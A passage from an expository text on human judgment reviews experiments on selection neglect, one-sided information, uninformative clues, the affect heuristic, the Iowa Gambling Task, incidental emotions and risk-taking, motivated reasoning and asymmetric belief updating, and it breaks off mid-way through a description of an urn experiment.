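The medical problem includes all the necessary numbers, but in ordinary life someone has often chosen which facts to pass on. Selection neglect means treating this filtered evidence as a fair sample. For example, newspapers report terrorist attacks but not the days without them, and social networks may drop stories that contradict what a user has said before.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) built a filter of this kind into a game at the University of Bonn and told the players how it worked. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and players earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each player first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A program then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only if it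 would otherwise have shown fewer than three. Players had to answer test questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

Suppose the draws are 130, 110, 150, 130, 50 and 70. A player sees the first 130, guesses "above 100", and then sees 110, 150 and 130. The last two numbers stay hidden. The four visible numbers have an average of 130. But the program would have shown her any other number above 100, so each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 the best guess for both:

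(130 + 110 + 150 + 130 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The true average is about 107. A player who reports 130 has been misled by a filter whose rules she could recite.

A control group saw the same visible numbers, but in place of each hidden number they saw 70 if it was below 100 and 130 if it was above. They had the same information as the other players, but all of it was on the screen. In a task where the two methods also gave 130 and 110, the control group answered 109.8 on average, while players who had to think of the hidden numbers themselves answered 119.4. The two groups differed in the same direction in all eight tasks.

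Few people consistently corrected halfway, even though the average of 119 might suggest that everyone did. Enke worked out each player's most typical response, and for 60% of them it was either the fully Bayesian answer or the plain average of the visible numbers. Roughly half the players stuck to one identifiable rule, and 87% of that group typically gave one of these two answers. The other players were erratic. Of 150 players who were not close to the Bayesian answer, 51 typically neglected the hidden numbers completely, while most of the others leaned towards neglect by amounts that varied from task to task.

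Enke's further experiments mostly suggest that players never thought of the hidden numbers, rather than knowing about them and being unable to correct for them. Almost 80% of players gave the right answer when he asked them directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100. He also ran a version with no filter, in which players saw four of eight numbers, chosen at random. They only had to assume that the other four averaged 100, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as before.

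He then made the arithmetic on the visible numbers harder without changing the reasoning needed about the hidden ones. In a simple version, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, the numbers above 100 were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150, and those below were still all 70. In both versions, a player who had guessed "above 100" knew that any hidden number was a 70. On a scale where 0 is the Bayesian answer and 1 is full neglect, the complex version raised neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, even though players spent longer on it. They were apparently so occupied with adding up the visible numbers that they forgot the hidden ones.

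An on-screen reminder to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. This closed roughly half of the gap between filtered players and the control group. Players who had practiced on six tasks, and saw the true answer after each pair, neglected the hidden numbers as much as players who had no practice. They could see from the true answers that they were wrong but not why, and because the draws were random, even a perfect player would have been wrong most of the time.

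In Enke's game, players knew that a filter existed, which side it favoured and how many numbers it had removed. A newspaper reader usually knows none of this, so she could do worse. People may do better than the players when a seller has an obvious motive, since they already expect a car advertisement to leave out the car's faults. The game had no such seller.

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested what happens when people have no warning. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay where it was and hope for rain. The control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Other participants read only one side's three arguments and the neutral point. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share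 was 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

Gehlbach and colleagues found that people given half the arguments rated their information as adequate as often as people given all of them, and felt just as competent to decide. Those with half the arguments were also more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each group expected most other people to agree with it. The researchers call this the illusion of information adequacy, and compare it to a driver who honks at the car in front for not moving, then sees a mother pushing a pram across the road.

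Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that readers could hardly have known the researchers had removed half the article. The readers' extra confidence would make sense if the article were a fair summary, since three arguments that agree are more convincing than six that conflict. Their mistake was assuming it was fair. When every argument in a dispute over closing a school points the same way, readers ought to wonder what the other side would say, and few seem to have done so.

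The researchers also predicted that first impressions would stick. They gave half of the one-sided readers a second article with the missing arguments and asked them to choose again. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that 52% of the group now recommended merging, close to the 55% in the control group. Their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that few people hold strong opinions about an imaginary school, and that on a question such as capital punishment the second article might have changed far fewer minds.

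People also misjudge how much evidence they are going to use. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien ran seven studies comparing how much information people predicted they or others would want before deciding with how much people actually used. On subjects from new foods to political candidates and possible spouses, people made up their minds sooner than predicted. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, from 2024, which succeeded. That result carries some weight because the same project repeated 26 experiments and only 14 held up.

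Stopping early can be sensible, as it was for Simon's house seller, but it becomes a problem when people use less evidence than they expected to. Someone who expects to read ten reviews before choosing a doctor, but decides after two, may remember the decision as more careful than it was. Dogmatic people tend to search less than others, and many people avoid information they expect to dislike, which would shorten the search further.

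### Details that are not evidence

The opposite of neglect is giving weight to uninformative evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 379 people at the University of Siena. Participants read about a series of thefts in a small town, committed by one of two men. Over ten rounds they received clues, and after each they reported how likely each man was to be guilty. They knew that a clue would point to the real thief 45% of the time, to the innocent man 30% of the time, and to neither 25% of the time.

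A clue against one man therefore has a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5. If the odds start even, three clues against the same man bring them to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. A clue that mentions neither man is equally likely whoever did it, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 77%. Many participants instead moved back towards 50%, often all the way even if they had been fairly sure before.

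The story format made this worse. A second group faced the same problem as an abstract puzzle about coloured balls from one of two urns, in which a white ball was the neutral event. A third group read the theft story, but saw a message that there was no new clue in place of each neutral one. After neutral events, the average distance from the correct answer was 0.14 for the full story, 0.10 for the urns and 0.05 for the story with no-clue messages. More than 60% of people in every group changed their answer at least slightly after a neutral event, so part of the error came from people moving the slider without a reason. But the large errors came mostly from explicit neutral clues, and the story did not increase errors when it contained nothing irrelevant.

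One plausible reason is that people confuse "this clue favours neither man", which describes one round, with "the evidence favours neither man", which describes all of them. They may also assume that a storyteller wouldn't mention a detail without a purpose, although this experiment gave them the exact probabilities. Their answers resemble the 50% that people gave for Dick in 1973 after reading a sketch that told them nothing about his profession.

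In computer simulations based on the results, people who reacted this way took longer to become sure enough to act and held less accurate beliefs. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that a communicator could exploit the effect without lying. For example, a company that has to disclose bad news could surround it with true but irrelevant details, leaving some readers less sure that the news was bad.

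## What do feelings do to a judgment when the evidence is thin?

The players in Enke's game had no reason to care which numbers the computer had hidden, and probably few people in Siena felt strongly about an imaginary thief. Outside the laboratory, people often have feelings while they judge, and psychologists divide these feelings by their source. An integral emotion comes from the matter being judged, like a nervous passenger's fear of flying. An incidental emotion comes from something else, like the irritation Ruth carries into the office after a quarrel at home.

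A feeling's likelihood ratio depends on its source. Suppose Ruth feels uneasy with 40% of untrustworthy people and 20% of others. If something in Paul's manner makes her uneasy, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of his being untrustworthy, which is weak evidence. If the unease is left over from a bad morning, she would have felt it whoever sat opposite her, so the ratio is 1 and the unease is no evidence about Paul. Ruth may not know which kind of unease she has, because the two can feel the same.

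An integral emotion can also mislead. People who are afraid of flying sometimes drive instead, although driving is far more dangerous. Their fear is about flying itself, but it is a poor guide to how often planes crash.

### One feeling, two answers

Early researchers on risk perception noticed that the riskier people think a technology or activity is, the less good they think it does. In reality, risk and benefit are either unrelated or rise together, since something that does people little good is unlikely to be very dangerous as well. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the inverse link in people's ratings depended on how they felt about the technology or activity in general.

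Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by consulting their overall feeling about it. To say how dangerous nuclear power is, a person would otherwise have to recall accidents, estimate their frequency and weigh them against safeguards she knows little about. Consulting her feeling is much easier. If she feels bad about nuclear power, she answers that the risk is high and the benefits are low, even if she has evidence about only one of them, or about neither. The researchers called this the affect heuristic ("affect" is the psychologists' word for feeling good or bad).

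Two experiments tested whether feelings drive the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In one, people had to judge in a hurry. Having no time to think should make them rely more on feeling and so strengthen the link, and it did. In the other, people received information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and the researchers checked whether their rating of the other quality changed too.

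*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each person read only one kind of text, which presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low. If one feeling lies behind both ratings, a change in the rating that the text addressed should move the other rating the opposite way.

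| What the text presented | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed, even though the text led people to rate the benefits considerably lower. The text on natural gas, for example, explained that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such information may be too bland to stir much feeling, while risks stir it easily. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, in which case their knowledge of the world limits the effect of feeling. The results from 2000 seem to show the same gap.

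The inverse link looks stronger in summary figures than it typically is within one person. In 2000 the correlation between changes in the two ratings was −0.74, and in the replication it was −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the British. Each of the replication's two figures rests on only 12 points, one for every combination of text and technology, and each point combines many people's answers. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked young Swedes to rate 64 activities, from skydiving to playing chess. The correlation was −0.85 for the average ratings, but typically −0.50 when calculated separately for each person.

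Skagerlund and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that people contrast risk and benefit on purpose when they rate them side by side. When one group rated only the risks and another rated only the benefits, the correlation was −0.86, practically the same as when people rated both.

These results do not prove that feeling causes the link. Efendic and colleagues changed what people read but did not measure how people felt about the technologies, and they acknowledge that a "colder" process could produce the same results. People may take "risky" to mean roughly "bad" and "beneficial" to mean roughly "good", and so report one general opinion twice. A reader who learns that a technology is more dangerous than she thought might also reasonably start to doubt what its promoters told her about its benefits. The replication shows that information on one question changes people's answers to another,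 but not how much of that change comes from emotion.

### The patients who felt too little

Even if people use feelings as a shortcut, they may not decide better without them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people who lack certain emotional reactions cannot decide well, however clever they are.

Damasio's argument began with brain injuries. In 1848 Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his eye socket and out the top of his skull. His intellect seemed intact, but he could no longer keep a job, and he made reckless financial decisions. Scholars have disputed details of Damasio's account of Gage, but Damasio also had patients of his own. One, whom he called Elliot, had lost much the same region to a tumour: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eye sockets. Elliot did at least as well as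 other people on tests of memory, attention, reasoning and social knowledge, but in daily life he could not plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had trouble feeling and expressing emotion, and Damasio suspected that this caused their bad decisions.

*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes the theory that Damasio built on these cases. Suppose a woman makes a choice that turns out badly, and her heart, gut, muscles and skin react. Her brain connects the reaction with choices of that kind. When she next considers such an option, part of the reaction returns before she has decided, either in her body or as her brain's forecast of what her body would do. Damasio called the returning reaction a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. She may feel it in her gut, or it may influence her without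 her noticing. An unpleasant marker removes an option from consideration, and slower reasoning then deals with the promising options that remain. In this theory, emotion shortens a search that would otherwise be too long, a problem that Simon also worked on.

### Four decks and a hundred cards

The main test of the theory is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced in 1994. A player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and four identical-looking decks of cards. She turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins her something, and some cards also carry a penalty. She knows that some decks are worse than others, but not which, and she doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) gives the payments as follows.

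| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in every 10 cards | Net result of 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money in the long run. Bechara and Damasio thought players could not work this out exactly during the game and would have to rely on hunches. Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, but six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring A and B. The patients also did badly in another version of the game, where the good decks had heavy immediate losses and even larger gains later, so they were not simply greedy for large wins. The Iowa researchers called the patients' condition "myopia for the future".

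In 1996 the researchers also recorded skin conductance, which rises briefly when a person is emotionally aroused. Both the 12 healthy players and the 7 patients reacted after they won or lost. With time, the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they chose a card, more strongly when they were about to pick from a bad deck. The patients never developed this early reaction.

A year later the researchers interrupted the game every ten cards to ask players what they thought was going on. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. Before they reported any hunch, their skin had begun to react ahead of bad choices and they had started to prefer the good decks. Three in ten healthy players never reached a clear understanding but played well anyway. Half of the six patients understood the game but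 still chose badly.

These results seemed to show that the body can learn from a few dozen cards before the mind does. The Iowa researchers had asked players only broad questions, such as what they knew about the game. In 2004, the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland tested the claim by asking 20 healthy players detailed questions about each deck after every 20 cards. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and had a reasonable idea of how much the decks paid. Some had useful knowledge after the first 20 cards. Another 20 players, who were asked the original questions, played equally well, so the detailed questions had not taught players which decks to choose.

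This finding offers a simpler explanation for the skin reactions. A player who knows that deck B sometimes costs $1,250 has good reason to be nervous when she reaches for it. Her nervousness would then result from what she knows and would not be guiding her.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had attacked the wrong claim. The hypothesis is that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not they also know the facts. They argued that if knowledge produced the early skin reactions, the patients who understood the game should have had them too. Those patients did not, and they lost money. Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance or tested any patients.

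Dunn and colleagues regard this reply as a retreat, because the Iowa researchers had earlier stressed that unconscious signals come before knowledge. They add that the weaker claim is hard to tell apart from other accounts of decision-making. The patients are still the best evidence for the hypothesis, but in that experiment only about three of them understood the game and played badly. The same injury could also have removed the skin reactions and, separately, the ability to change a habit, and Maia and McClelland suggested a difficulty of this second kind. Decks A and B pay more per card, so a player has to give up a preference that was bringing rewards. Bechara and colleagues answered that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, as others do, but return to it sooner and more often. They also argued that the signal to stop is itself a somatic marker, which makes the hypothesis harder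 to refute.

Other experiments raised doubts about what the skin reactions measure. Dunn and colleagues describe one by Tomb and others, who changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but their skin now reacted more strongly before choosing them. The reactions may therefore reflect how much is at stake on a card, whether or not the deck is bad. In another experiment, with 96 students, only the best third showed stronger reactions before bad choices, but the middle third also learned the game.

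Healthy players are also less farsighted than the early reports implied. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that healthy people chose deck B about as often as deck D. Both decks have one penalty in every ten cards, but in the long run B loses money and D makes it. Many players seem to avoid frequent losses and pay less attention to long-run returns.

### A reaction before each card

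In 2019 Boban Simonovic and colleagues combined the available studies of skin conductance in the game. They found a small to moderate link between larger early reactions and better play. Players also reacted more strongly before choosing from the risky decks.

Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, argue that most of this research tested the wrong claim. Damasio's hypothesis is that, within one person, a reaction before a particular card affects the choice of that card. Researchers had usually averaged each player's 100 reactions, counted her good choices, and compared one player with another. A player with a high average may do better simply because she is more alert or more involved in the game. Averages also hide the order of events. A player who begins with the bad decks and ends with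 the good ones gets the same total as a player who does the opposite.

They therefore split every reaction into two parts:

reaction before this card = the player's own average + the difference on this card

The average shows how reactive she is compared with other players, and the difference shows whether she is more aroused than usual at that moment. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues applied this method to earlier data from 49 people who had played the standard game. A player's average did not reliably predict her choices, but the difference did. Surprisingly, when a player's reaction was one standard deviation above her own average, the odds that she would choose a risky deck were 14% higher. That would raise a 50% probability to about 53%. The effect appeared only in roughly the first 30 cards.

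The researchers suggest that the reaction starts as an early signal of risk and later becomes a warning that steers the player away from the bad decks. Their data support only the first claim. The change during the game was not statistically significant, and arousal before a risky choice could equally be excitement about a large win. Their criticism of averaging is persuasive, but it also applies to the 2019 result, because a link between players' averages and their success is little evidence that a gut feeling improves a particular decision. Defenders of the hypothesis have acknowledged that its weakest part is the evidence that bodily reactions have a causal effect.

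Emotional reactions may help with some decisions and harm others. Bechara and colleagues themselves note that patients with this kind of brain damage decide better than healthy people in some tasks.

### Moods from somewhere else

In the gambling task, the decks produced the emotions, so a player could reasonably learn from them. Her mood when she sat down had nothing to do with the cards. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed an explanation of how such a mood could still affect a judgment, known as feelings as information. In their account, a person who finds a question hard asks herself how she feels about it and takes her current feeling as the answer, although it may come from something else. Ruth, irritable after her quarrel, would read her irritation as a reaction to Paul. Because her mistake would be about the source of the feeling, it should weaken if she remembered the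 quarrel.

In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had read a distressing story about a death gave higher estimates of how common many causes of death were, including causes the story did not mention. The story seemed to have left readers with a general bad feeling that raised all their estimates.

Researchers at first expected all unpleasant emotions to work in this way. In 2000, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed a different account, the appraisal-tendency framework, in which each emotion involves a characteristic view of events. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but a frightened person sees events as uncertain and beyond her control, while an angry person sees them as certain and under control. According to the framework, people carry that view over to unrelated questions until the problem that caused the emotion has gone. Fear should therefore make people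 pessimistic and cautious, and anger should make them optimistic and willing to take risks, much as happiness does.

Lerner and Keltner tested this in four studies, published in 2001. In the first three they measured how fearful or angry people generally were. Angry people gave more optimistic estimates of their own futures and preferred riskier options, while fearful people did the opposite. The researchers made people frightened or angry only in the fourth study.

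Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers (2022), in *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, combined 28 experiments on particular incidental emotions. The effects differed by emotion, partly as the framework predicts. Playing for real money made no detectable difference, and neither did describing the options as gains or as losses, but the researchers noted that small samples might have hidden such differences.

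### Larger tests

*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, published by Lu, Efendic and Feldman in December 2025, reports a replication, with 780 Americans, of Lerner and Keltner's first three experiments. Reviewers accepted the study's plan before data collection began. Participants filled in questionnaires about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they usually were. They also estimated their chances of events such as having a heart attack, winning an award or travelling to Europe. Finally, they chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a made-up pandemic.

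The results were mixed. As the framework predicts, fearful people were less optimistic about their futures, while angry and happy people were more optimistic. But for unpleasant events alone, both angry and fearful people were pessimistic, as a simple theory of good and bad feelings would predict. In the pandemic problem, angrier people were somewhat more willing to gamble, and fear made no detectable difference. Lu and colleagues point out that this matches the meta-analysis of 28 experiments, in which anger increased people's willingness to take risks and fear had no clear effect.

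Hope provided a new test of the framework because it is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. The framework predicts that hopeful people will resemble fearful people when they judge ambiguous events, but they resembled happy people and were more optimistic.

Lu and colleagues found that anger went with optimism only after they statistically held fear and happiness constant. Before that adjustment, angrier participants were slightly less optimistic, with a correlation of −0.15, and they also tended to be fearful and unhappy. The result therefore describes how anger relates to optimism among people who are equally fearful and happy. The raw correlation is a better guide to how optimistic an angry stranger is likely to be.

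These experiments also can't show that emotions cause the estimates, because the researchers measured what people were like without changing what they felt. A man whose health and career have gone badly may be fearful and also have good reason to expect less from the future. As in Kunda's dispute over "hot" and "cold" thinking, a difference in prior beliefs could produce the pattern even if feelings had no effect.

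Experiments that change people's emotions avoid this problem, and the largest found no effect on risk-taking. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) tested about 7,000 people online in a gambling task with real money. Some saw no film before the task, while others watched clips chosen to evoke calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. A separate group watched the clips and rated their emotions, which changed strongly in the intended ways. Yet people took about as much risk after sad or frightening clips as they did after happy ones or no film at all.

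With a sample of this size, chance is unlikely to have hidden a substantial effect. This result is stronger than the average of 28 mostly smaller experiments, but no group watched clips that evoked only anger, the emotion with the best support in the earlier research. If sadness makes people cautious and anger makes them bold, a film that evokes both could have no net effect.

A smaller project came to the same conclusion using news reports. In *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* (2025), researchers at Adelphi University showed some participants a report about a car crash and others a report about train timetables. Everyone then wrote about their feelings for two minutes and made imaginary choices between a guaranteed $5 and a gamble. Half of the gambles showed the full odds, while the rest had a grey bar hiding part of them, so that participants had less information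 and their feelings could influence them more.

People who saw the crash video felt clearly worse than the others but gambled as often. In the first study, of 74 students, they took gambles with known odds 51% of the time, compared with 50% in the other group. Both groups were more cautious when the odds were hidden, and the video did not increase that caution. A second study with 229 people gave the same result. Both fear and anger rose after the video in the first study, so opposite effects could again have cancelled out.

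Unlike some recent experiments, *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) found that emotions from one situation affected how people valued options in another, and that the effect was stronger when the odds were unclear. Only men showed the effect, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The analysis of what participants said they felt also cast doubt on some of the links that others had claimed between particular emotions and risk.

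### Feelings that seem to be about the matter

Most of these newer experiments measured how people gamble, but feelings may influence what people believe more than what they bet. In the replication by Lu and colleagues, fear correlated at −0.39 with people's optimism about their own lives and at −0.03 with their willingness to gamble in the pandemic problem. People have no table of the odds that they will win an award or lose their job, so they have to estimate them from whatever comes to mind, whereas the pandemic problem includes the numbers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the estimates covered many events and the gambling measure only one imaginary problem, and because people's lives might affect their fears rather than the reverse.

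The effect found in the technology experiments has the firmest support. It appeared in two countries, in the same direction as in 2000, and moved ratings by up to a full point on a ten-point scale. It concerns information about the thing people were judging. The evidence that an unrelated mood affects risky choices is weaker. A collection of small experiments partly matched the predictions, but the test with 7,000 people found no effect, so any average effect must be small.

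The news study suggests an explanation for the difference that fits Schwarz and Clore's account. An unrelated feeling may change a decision only if the person mistakes it for a reaction to the decision itself. Someone who has just watched a film about a bereavement knows why she is sad, and has no reason to blame the gamble on the next screen. The explanation is plausible, but neither the film experiment nor the news experiment varied how easily people could tell where their feelings came from, so it remains a guess about why the effects were missing.

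If the guess is right, feelings are more likely to mislead people in ordinary life than in the laboratory, because their source is often hard to see. Ruth likes Paul partly because he reminds her of an old friend. The resemblance is no evidence of how he treats confidential files, but to Ruth her warmth is simply a feeling about Paul. She would have a good chance of discounting the effect of a sad film she had watched that morning, but she is much less likely to notice that she trusts Paul partly because he looks like her friend.

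## Do people come to believe what they want to believe?

Ruth wants to be rid of the confidential file but can only hand it over if Paul is trustworthy, so she has a directional goal of concluding that he is. She can't trust him just by deciding to, so if her wish affects her judgment, it must do so by changing how she reasons.

### A case that would convince a neutral observer

In a theory Kunda proposed in 1990, a person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade somebody with no stake in it. She searches her memory for facts that support the conclusion and for rules of reasoning that lead to it, and she may combine them into new beliefs. If she finds enough support, she accepts the conclusion, and otherwise she gives it up. Because she has reasoned from real evidence, she thinks she has been objective. She doesn't notice that her wish influenced which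 evidence came to mind, or that the opposite wish might have led her to an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

Kunda tested parts of this with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong. They persuaded some people that being extraverted is an advantage and others that being introverted is, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. People persuaded to value introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and in another study they recalled such memories faster. Known extraverts who had been persuaded to value introversion also described themselves as a little less outgoing, but still as much more outgoing than introverts did.

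Wishes can also affect judgments of other people. In an experiment by William Klein and Kunda, people watched a man get a perfect score on history questions. Those who expected to be his partner in a quiz rated his knowledge higher than those who expected to be his opponent. His future opponents also thought the average student would do well on the questions and that luck mattered more, which would make his score less impressive. Even so, they rated him above average. The roles were assigned at random, so different prior beliefs can't explain the gap.

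What people want may even determine whether they use a base rate. Ginossar and Trope (1987) gave people the cab problem and asked some of them to answer as the lawyer for the cab company the witness had accused. Unlike most people, these participants used the base rate when it helped their client. As Kunda acknowledged, they may have thought harder and found the right rule, without searching for one that suited them.

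### Search, recall, scrutiny and stopping

A wish could in principle affect any stage of a judgment, from choosing what to read to deciding when to stop, but the evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer to look at information that agrees with them. Even clinical psychologists do this when making a diagnosis. Another meta-analysis found that people are also better at remembering information that agrees with them, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies.

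These results are hard to interpret because people sometimes have good reason to seek out or remember what they dislike, such as wanting to prepare a reply to it. If researchers treat both forgetting an unwelcome fact and remembering it as evidence that a wish influenced memory, no result could count against the theory. Most experiments have studied how closely people scrutinize evidence, which avoids this problem.

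The best-known study of this question is a 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies that used different methods. One found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted. They criticised the other one for its small sample, selection of cases or lack of controls. These are reasonable objections, but whether students raised them depended on the study's result. By the end, both sides said they held their original opinions more strongly, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence.

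Kunda pointed out that when students had seen only the result of a single study, before reading any criticism of it, both sides moved towards its conclusion. They resisted unwelcome evidence only after the researchers gave them objections to it. This fits her claim that people need a justification for believing what they want, but it leaves open whether the students would have thought of the objections themselves.

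Later researchers have confirmed the double standard more firmly than the hardening of opinions. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people strongly favoured their own side when rating essays on two controversial issues. People also reported that their views on capital punishment had become more extreme, especially if they had held strong views to begin with. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes moving from a moderate opinion to an extreme one, which is polarisation in the usual sense, from starting out neutral and settling on a moderate opinion. It found that polarisation in the usual sense was real but infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020), who also repeated the 1979 experiment, found no sign in three larger survey experiments that unwelcome evidence pushed people further into their original views.

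Students who doubt a study that contradicts them may be relying on what they already believed rather than on what they want to believe. Kunda tried to separate these explanations in an experiment published in 1987. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. Men and women presumably had similar opinions about caffeine beforehand, so the women's doubt seems to have come from the threat to their own health.

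Researchers have used medical tests to observe the extra scrutiny people give to unwelcome evidence. In the 1980s Peter Ditto, John Jemmott and others tested students for an invented enzyme deficiency. Students told they had the deficiency thought the test less accurate, and the deficiency less serious, than students told they did not. In a 1992 study by Ditto and David Lopez, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some had read that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished, were more likely to repeat it, and mentioned more unusual recent events that might have affected the result.

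Some of this checking was sensible. A student who feels well and gets a sign of an uncommon illness should suspect a false alarm, as the Harvard question about a rare disease showed. But the healthy result was worth some checking too, and people who got it accepted it more quickly.

Ditto and Lopez also found that people's preferences affect when they stop looking for information. Participants had to decide which of two students, one of them unpleasant, was more intelligent. They needed less information to conclude that the unpleasant student was less intelligent than to conclude the reverse.

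Stopping early can bias a conclusion even if a person reads every piece of evidence correctly. Suppose each clue is equally likely to be welcome or unwelcome. Someone who always looks at two clues will see only welcome evidence a quarter of the time. Someone who looks at a second clue only if the first is unwelcome will see only welcome evidence half the time. A careful reasoner would remember that a single clue is weak evidence, but others may not.

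### Good and bad news about oneself

Participants in these experiments could argue about the quality of the evidence. Economists removed that freedom by telling people exactly how reliable each piece of news was, so that Bayesian updating gives one correct answer. A common way to measure departures from it, which Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, takes from Markus Möbius and colleagues, starts from the rule in logarithms, where multiplying odds becomes adding:

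log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

A perfect updater has a weight w of 1. Someone who trusts good news too much and bad news too little has a larger w for good news than for bad news. Researchers call this asymmetric updating.

Möbius and colleagues gave students an intelligence test and then sent them messages, correct three times out of four, about whether they had scored in the top half. Students adjusted their beliefs too little after all the messages, but more after good news than bad. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and looks. After good news, people revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral version of the task, it made no difference whether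 the news was good or bad. According to Barron, the asymmetry was clear for looks but not for intelligence.

Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had estimated for themselves. Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern without any bias. A woman who has never smoked may rightly think her risk of lung cancer is below average. If she then learns that the average is higher than her estimate, the researchers count this as bad news, although she may have expected it and have no reason to change her estimate. Garrett and Sharot replied that the effect holds despite such objections.

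Economists' results are also mixed. Of the experiments that Barron reviewed, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news, and five, including his own, found no difference. Alexander Coutts compared news about people themselves, news about money and news with no value attached. His participants responded more to bad news, and the asymmetry was the same for all three kinds, so their wishes are unlikely to have caused it.

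One promising explanation for the disagreement is that studies differ in whether participants expect to learn the truth. Drobner (2022) found that people favour good news more when they don't expect to learn the truth at the end of the experiment. People presumably find a flattering belief less attractive if they expect it to be corrected.

### Good news about other things

If people trust good news because it is pleasant to believe, the effect should also appear when the news has nothing to do with their own qualities. Barron tested this with money. He showed 222 people in London and Berlin two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. A computer chose one urn, and participants knew the odds of each choice. They saw five draws from the chosen urn, one at a time, and after each draw reported how likely it was that the urn was the mostly blue one.

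For some participants, both urns paid 10p (or the same in euros). For the others, the mostly blue urn paid £10 and the other urn 10p, so every blue ball was good news. Each blue ball favoured the mostly blue urn by a likelihood ratio of 5/3, as strongly as a red ball favoured the other urn.

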